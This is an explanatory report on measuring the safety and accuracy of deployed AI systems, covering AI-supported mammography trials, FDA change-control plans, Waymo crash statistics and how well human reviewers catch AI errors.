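The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the later analysis, radiologists found 6.4 per thousand with AI and 5.0 without, and had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

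Radiologists who detect more cancers could still be finding harmless tumours and missing dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, those not detected by screening but found before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

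The 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the team had decided to accept the AI arrangement if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. The upper limit of 1.18 just meets this standard of "non-inferiority". The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the data also fit no change or a modest increase. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the team presents these counts only as description.

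Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. A screening programme needs specificity this high because fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. For every thousand women screened, radiologists recall about 15 healthy women to find six cancers. If specificity were 90 per cent, as in the earlier example, they would recall about 99 healthy women.

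The higher sensitivity needs careful reading. The trial team could count only the cancers that someone diagnosed, so sensitivity is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = about 74%

Random assignment makes it likely that both groups began with about the same number of tumours. Yet screening and interval cancers together came to roughly 8.0 per thousand with AI and 6.8 without. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per thousand at screening, but interval cancers were only 0.2 per thousand lower. Most of the extra cancers found at screening must therefore be tumours that would otherwise have been found after the follow-up period, or never. Finding a dangerous tumour early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis, and treating it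 only does harm. The European panel thinks benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would help to settle this, because they should turn up fewer dangerous tumours if AI mainly finds such tumours sooner.

### How far the Swedish result travels

MASAI is much stronger evidence than any study of the Epic model, but for a narrower claim. It shows that one version of one program, used by Swedish radiologists with a particular rule for dividing the work, did about as well as two human readers on interval cancers and saved much of their time. In a country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, there is no second reading to save, so the program would have to improve detection to be worth using. A country with older scanners or a different mix of women would need its own check.

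The trial also does not show that AI could read mammograms alone, or that another company's product would perform as well. It was too short to show much about whether radiologists gradually lose skill or come to accept the program's mistakes.

Studies elsewhere make the result seem less specific to Sweden. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which AI-supported reading found 17 and 18 per cent more cancers. These are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but they point in the same direction.

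MASAI's results may also not apply exactly to newer versions of its software. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figure was almost the same (44.5 per cent against 45.0). Under MASAI's rule, the update would also have changed which women got a second reader.

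### Updates that regulators approve in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before companies can sell them. A company that later makes a significant change may have to apply again, which suits a pacemaker better than software that its maker could usefully retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) dates the final guidance to December 2024, and the FDA reissued it in August 2025.

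Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. In an invented example, the maker of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain its model every six months. It could promise to release a new version only if sensitivity stays above 80 per cent and specificity above 90 per cent at each of five hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and otherwise to keep the old version. The FDA would have to agree that those hospitals and limits were suitable. A plan for retraining would not let the company sell the alert for newborn babies, because that would be a new use.

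This arrangement makes the company state its standard for passing before it sees the results, so it can't lower that standard for a disappointing update. But a plan covers only changes the company makes. If a hospital opens a cancer ward or switches to a different blood test, the patients change while the software stays the same, and the plan may not require a new test. An update can also pass tests on stored records that don't show how doctors will respond to it.

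### Monitoring a system that changes what it measures

To notice such changes, someone has to keep comparing the software's output with what happens to patients. Dutta and colleagues did this every week for about five and a half months and found no decline, but their model was running silently, so staff were not acting on its alerts. Once staff act on the alerts, their actions change the records that the hospital would use to judge the model.

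Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, 30 of them for patients who are about to develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in ten of those patients. The records will show only 20 correct alerts, so the model will appear to have become worse because its alerts helped patients. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Sepsis-3 identifies suspected infection partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so if an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a doubtful case, the patient may count as having sepsis and the alert as correct.

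Wong, Currey and colleagues say that this problem has "no standard solution". They looked for signs of it in their data and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model arrived, which is reassuring but does not rule out errors that offset each other. Running both versions silently would have been a better test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital can more easily track how many alerts it receives and how often data are missing. A sudden jump in either is a reason to investigate, though a steady number of alerts does not prove that they still flag the right patients.

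Monitoring helps only if hospitals act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

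## How much driving shows that a driverless car is safe?

Researchers in Michigan could judge Epic's sepsis model on less than a year of records because about one hospital stay in 15 involved sepsis. Road deaths are far rarer. In 2025 the United States had about 1.10 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, or one for every 91 million, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). A company can therefore run driverless cars for years without a death and still have little evidence that they are as safe as human drivers.

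### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance *r* of being involved in a death on every mile, and that one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually take the rate at which such a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

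e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on an event's rate is about 3/*n* after *n* miles without the event. The rule works for anything countable, so a taxi firm with no breakdowns in 300 rides can claim only that fewer than about one ride in 100 ends in a breakdown.

To show a death rate no higher than 1.10 per 100 million miles, a company needs about 273 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

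The required mileage rises as human drivers become safer. The national rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. But the first half of the year is usually safer than the second, so the full-year 2025 rate is the better benchmark.

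Even a good car could easily fail this test.

| Car's true death rate | Deaths expected in 273 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 1.5 | 22% |
| One-tenth of the human rate | 0.3 | 74% |

After one death, the company would need about 431 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two about 572 million. Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

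They concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before releasing them. Companies can collect miles much faster once their cars carry the public, but by then the public is bearing the risk.

### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports on its safety data page that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent.

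The headline gives no counts, but they are easy to recover from the unrounded reduction of 94.82 per cent:

expected with human drivers = 55 ÷ 0.9482 = 58

observed = 58 − 55 = 3

A count of three is small enough for luck to matter. If crashes occur independently, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure of 58 is exact, that is 1 to 15 per cent of the human rate, or a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. Crashes may not be independent, though. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly counts of exits from autonomous mode in 2017–2019 varied about twice as much as independent events would. If serious crashes cluster in the same way, the interval should be wider.

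Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in three cities, where it counted none. The rule of three shows how high the true crash rate in each city could still plausibly be.

| | Miles | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

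The Los Angeles record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes there than human drivers do. The distance driven in Atlanta is too short to show the same for that city, because human drivers would be expected to have only about two serious crashes over that distance and might well have none.

The count of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three missed serious crashes would lower the overall reduction from 95 to 90 per cent, and 55 would eliminate it.

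Less severe crashes give a steadier estimate. Waymo had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with 1,024 expected from human drivers. Chance could shift this 82 per cent reduction by only about three percentage points in either direction, so the estimate depends more on the quality of the human benchmark.

### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. News reports and federal records show at least two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars by June 2026.

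In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another vehicle died. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that federal records showed this was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with no one in the driver's seat.

Waymo told the regulator that in September 2025 one of its cars in Tempe, near Phoenix, was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear corner (reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*). Another car then hit the motorcycle, and the rider died, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.

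These are probably two of the three serious crashes in Waymo's data. The city figures imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes another San Francisco crash, from October 2024. A car crossed the centre line and pushed an SUV into a Waymo stopped at a red light, and one person was seriously injured. In all three accounts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo or was pushed into it.

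At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, so two is not unusual. With two deaths, the 95 per cent upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the national rate. Waymo's mileage therefore does not show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, although it does not suggest that they are involved in more.

The comparison is also unfair to Waymo in one respect. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That makes one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so if it compares that count with crashes per mile for everyone, its cars can look twice as dangerous as they are. National death rates count each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Waymo avoids this mistake in its published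 comparisons by counting crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

With that method, one crash can sharply increase a small count. On 16 November 2026 a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into a second one, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person had life-threatening injuries. If the police classify those injuries as serious, the crash would add two to a count that stood at three in June.

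### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. The comparison does not show how Waymo's cars perform on freeways, or in snow, which is rare in all five areas it covers.

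It then adjusts for location, because crashes are more common in dense districts and taxis spend more time there. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.8 crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. Without the adjustment, a fleet as safe as human drivers would appear about 70 per cent more dangerous.

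Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day in the same way, since the mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too lenient if Waymo's cars drive less at night than other cars do, and too strict if they drive more.

The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own to the regulator. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate by counting every 68 reported crashes as 100. This gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. The national estimate may not fit each city, but without any correction the human rate would still be about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments,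 so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. A passenger whose alternative is a sober professional in a new car might want a stricter comparison. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober or professional drivers cover. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. Compared with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Newer cars make a better comparison than all cars, though some of their drivers are still drunk or distracted.

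### Who checks the figures?

Waymo chooses the categories, builds the benchmark and publishes the result. It says that its crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, which can investigate inconsistencies, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Waymo's own researchers developed the methods, which peer-reviewed journals have published. These safeguards make it unlikely that Waymo invented the result, but they give less assurance that its choices, such as which crashes to leave out, were fair.

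For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026), a journalist read the reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
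| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Half of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. According to the review, Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes, which is consistent with the company's safety claims. The review was independent, but it relied on reports that Waymo wrote.

Waymo's breakdown by type of crash supports this account. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes the figures were 169 and 88, a much smaller improvement. A rear-end crash usually involves one car that hits and one that is hit, so about 85 of the 169 human-driven cars would have been hit from behind. If other vehicles caused nearly all of Waymo's 88, its cars are hit from behind about as often as human-driven cars and almost never rear-end another vehicle. This suggests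 that Waymo's cautious braking has not made rear-end crashes much more common, though it may have contributed to some.

The clearest reason to question Waymo's own driving came in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before the impact, and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14. That comparison covers only how quickly the car reacted once the child appeared. A careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with, given the time of day and the children nearby. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

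### Software that changes during the count

Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, so an average over all those miles may not describe the version on the road today. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that test evidence stops being valid when a system changes.

Waymo says that pooling versions is common in car safety research and that smaller samples would give less certain results. Much of the driving is also recent. An earlier edition of Waymo's page listed 170.7 million miles in four areas through December 2025, and the total for the same four areas had reached 262.7 million by June, so more than a third of the miles were driven in those six months.

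At that pace, Waymo's cars drive about 3.5 million miles a week. By the rule of three, a new version would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.21, or about 14 million miles, without a serious crash to establish that its rate of such crashes is no higher than the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. That would take about a month if Waymo installed it on every car at once. The same test for deaths would take about a year and a half, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then. Waymo therefore needs another way to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

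### Blocked roads and crashes that leave no mark

Crash rates also leave out some of the harm a driverless car can do. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles went around it, but after more than two minutes, a fifth tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain.

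This crash would not appear in Waymo's comparison, because nothing touched the Waymo. It also happened on a freeway. Waymo explains that police records do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so counting its own untouched cars would make the comparison unfair. The rule is reasonable for comparing rates, but it leaves out crashes that a car helps cause without being touched, and cautious driverless cars may be especially likely to do this. Waymo says its figures include the risk from cars that stop unexpectedly, but that covers only crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped car.

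Crash figures leave out cases where a driverless car blocks an ambulance without a collision. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) records such complaints from San Francisco and Dallas. It is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is a reason to investigate rather than a measurement of how often this happens. Waymo's page gives no human benchmark for blocked roads. To make one, a city would have to record how often driverless and human-driven vehicles delay emergency crews, for how long, and over how many miles driven.

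### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company makes this argument before putting the system on the road. Waymo says its safety case describes the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. Waymo's overall claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. To support this claim, it divides possible hazards into groups and sets a standard the car must meet in each.

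The following fragment, about a single hazard, is invented.

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A child crosses the road in front of a stopped school bus |
| Claim | The car stops for the bus and does not move until the bus's red lights go off |
| Standard for passing | No more than one failure in 1,000 encounters |
| Evidence | 3,000 varied encounters, in simulation and on a test track, without a failure |
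| Assumption | The test buses look and behave like those in the city |
| Reason to reopen the case | A reported violation, new software or a new city |

By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a failure just meet the standard. But a fleet that meets 10,000 stopped buses a month could still commit ten violations a month despite that result. And if every test bus was in plain view, the tests provide little evidence about how the cars respond to a bus half hidden by a lorry. The main advantage of writing the argument down is that a reviewer can challenge the standard or the assumption before any child is at risk.

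Simulation can also provide evidence about crashes too rare to wait for. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) recreated real fatal crashes between human drivers and replaced the drivers with Waymo's software. According to Waymo, the simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The result depends on how realistic the simulation is. The crashes also all began with human mistakes, so the study could not reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, such as stopping beside a freeway ramp because its software did not allow it to continue.

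A good mileage record cannot replace a safety case. The record builds up only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and an average over millions of ordinary miles can hide a dangerous response to an unusual situation. Waymo says that its crash comparison does not determine whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides through a safety case for each release. But a company can overlook a hazard when it writes a safety case, and crash records can later reveal it.

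In a real example, Waymo's driverless cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin about 20 times, according to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, a Ukrainian news report. NHTSA investigated, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines accidents but does not regulate companies, opened a separate case. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall, which for a driverless car can mean a software update. Austin's school district said the violations had continued after an earlier update.

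Those violations would affect Waymo's injury statistics only if someone was hurt. They became known because the buses and the school district recorded them. The case also shows how a fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. Its cars all run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake, but a successful fix also reaches all of them.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

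When a Waymo car encounters something unusual, it can contact remote staff. They look at what its cameras show, answer queries from its software, such as whether a lane is closed, and can suggest a route. They do not normally steer or brake, and the software keeps control of the driving. Remote staff could not prevent most collisions anyway, because there is no time to consult them when, for example, a child runs into the road.

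This arrangement is a weak form of a human on the loop. One staff member can help many cars because nobody has to watch each one constantly, but the car usually has to detect that it needs help. If it misjudges a situation with high confidence, it may not request help at all.

Help can also take a long time to resolve a problem. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. Understanding AI reports that the car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. A passenger in Miami said that a Waymo stopped diagonally across a freeway ramp at the edge of its permitted area and waited 45 minutes for a tow truck. Staying still is usually the cautious choice after something goes wrong. In San Francisco in 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, instead pulled over after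 a collision and dragged a woman about 20 feet underneath it. Either stopping or moving can be dangerous, so someone has to understand the situation quickly.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed what can happen when many driverless cars need help at once. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and Waymo cars came to a halt at intersections. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at the same time that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

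Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each need help from a person once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is 250 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about four people busy. If a power cut makes every car need help ten times an hour, the work rises to 5,000 minutes, enough for about 83 people. A company with 20 people on duty, far more than it normally needs, would then have less than a quarter of the staff required.

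A company testing its remote assistance therefore has to simulate disruption across a whole city as well as problems with a single car. Waymo says an outside auditor found that its programme follows the industry's best practices. To judge how well the programme works, a city would also need to know how long cars wait for an answer when demand is highest, and how often the answer is wrong.

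## How well do people catch an AI system's errors?

Waymo's remote staff can usually wait until a car signals that it needs help. Someone who reviews an AI system's loan decisions or diagnoses has to find the errors without such a signal. Reviewers can also override correct outputs, so review reduces errors only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of the errors, but one overrides 1 per cent of the correct decisions and the other overrides 5 per cent.

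| | Overrides 1% of correct outputs | Overrides 5% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer misses | 20 | 20 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Total errors after review | about 30 | about 68 |

The reviewer in the right-hand column finds just as many errors, yet the company would have made fewer mistakes with no reviewer at all. The break-even point is 30 ÷ 950, or about 3.2 per cent of correct outputs. In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, review reduces errors when:

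share of wrong outputs overridden ÷ share of correct outputs overridden > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

If 5 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong, a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one for most overrides to be of wrong outputs. If 1 per cent are wrong, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely, so a more accurate system needs a reviewer who is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

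This count treats all errors as equally bad. If a false accusation of fraud does far more harm than a missed fraud, a company can let reviewers cancel accusations but not add them. Reviewers will still make some correct outputs wrong, but only by clearing guilty customers.

People in experiments often fall well short of the break-even point. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of trials, so to break even, participants had to be three times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. They were only 1.4 times as likely. Per 1,000 trials, they corrected 97 of the AI's errors but replaced 208 correct answers with wrong ones, so errors rose from 250 to 361.

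*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a study in which medical specialists assessed cases of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. They reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong AI suggestion in about 5 per cent of cases, but disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16 per cent.

### When people and AI do better together

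*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations so that different kinds of score could be compared.

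| Human-AI combination compared with | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the experiments, the AI was 73 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were 55 per cent accurate. People with AI advice reached 69 per cent, which was still below the AI alone. When the task was identifying birds, the combination did better than either alone. The AI again scored 73 per cent, while people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who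 are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

This is awkward for companies, which often automate a task because the AI does it better than their staff. In those cases, having a person make every final decision tends to lower average performance.

The experiments are not enough to decide whether a company should remove its reviewers. They measured average performance, but a reviewer may be there to prevent one rare disaster. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are weak evidence about staff who see only selected cases. The results also varied enormously between experiments. The benchmark is slightly too hard to beat because it uses whichever score came out higher, and the higher score partly reflects some luck.

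*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in studies of generative AI. The team used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the comparison with the better of the two, and the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' mistakes may remain. People working with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

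### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this bias leads to errors of omission and commission, citing Skitka and colleagues' 1999 research and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. A nurse makes an error of omission by not examining a feverish patient because the sepsis software sent no alert, and an error of commission by following a false alert even though the test results suggest something other than sepsis.

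Expertise gives some protection against an AI system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

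Rarer errors may be harder to catch. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because people then have good reason to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day will on average see five errors a day if 5 per cent are wrong, but only one every two working weeks if one in 1,000 is. The experiments in which at least a quarter of the advice was wrong cannot show how alert such a reviewer would be.

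Time pressure makes checking harder. Someone with 1,000 decisions to review in a seven-hour day has about 25 seconds for each. Sterz and colleagues warn that a person with only seconds to respond may not learn enough to judge the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

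Some reviewers would also get the case wrong on their own. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested 228 physicians on difficult written cases. Without AI advice, they chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. A hospital cannot expect these physicians to recognise most of an AI system's bad advice on such cases.

### Doctors with faulty advice

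*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from AI errors. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

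Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all the cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups scored equally on those three, the gap in the three altered cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

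The trial was small, used fictitious cases and had errors in half of them. It had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also included no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped, though not enough.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent with the model. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6 per cent of the time. A model's advice can therefore improve doctors' average accuracy while making them poor at catching its errors.

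### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. A reviewer who no longer does the work may lose the ability to judge it.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four centres in Poland began using it to detect growths in late 2021. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the data ran from September 2021 to March 2022.

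Before doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 105). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed over those months could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). There is also evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their results on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal".

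A loss of unaided skill might do patients little harm if the AI were always available, because many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. The loss would matter when the software failed, or when a hospital relied on the doctor to notice what the software had missed. To measure the loss properly, hospitals could introduce AI at randomly chosen times and keep testing doctors without it.

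### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. The system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to STPP (2024), a University of Michigan policy programme. Penalties could reach 400 per cent. Those affected eventually won a $20 million settlement.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

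| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

The 93 per cent figure often cited in accounts of the scandal comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017).

Investigators seem to have helped, but the table cannot show by how much. The state did not refer cases to them at random, so those cases may have included more real fraud to begin with. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant did nothing wrong. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

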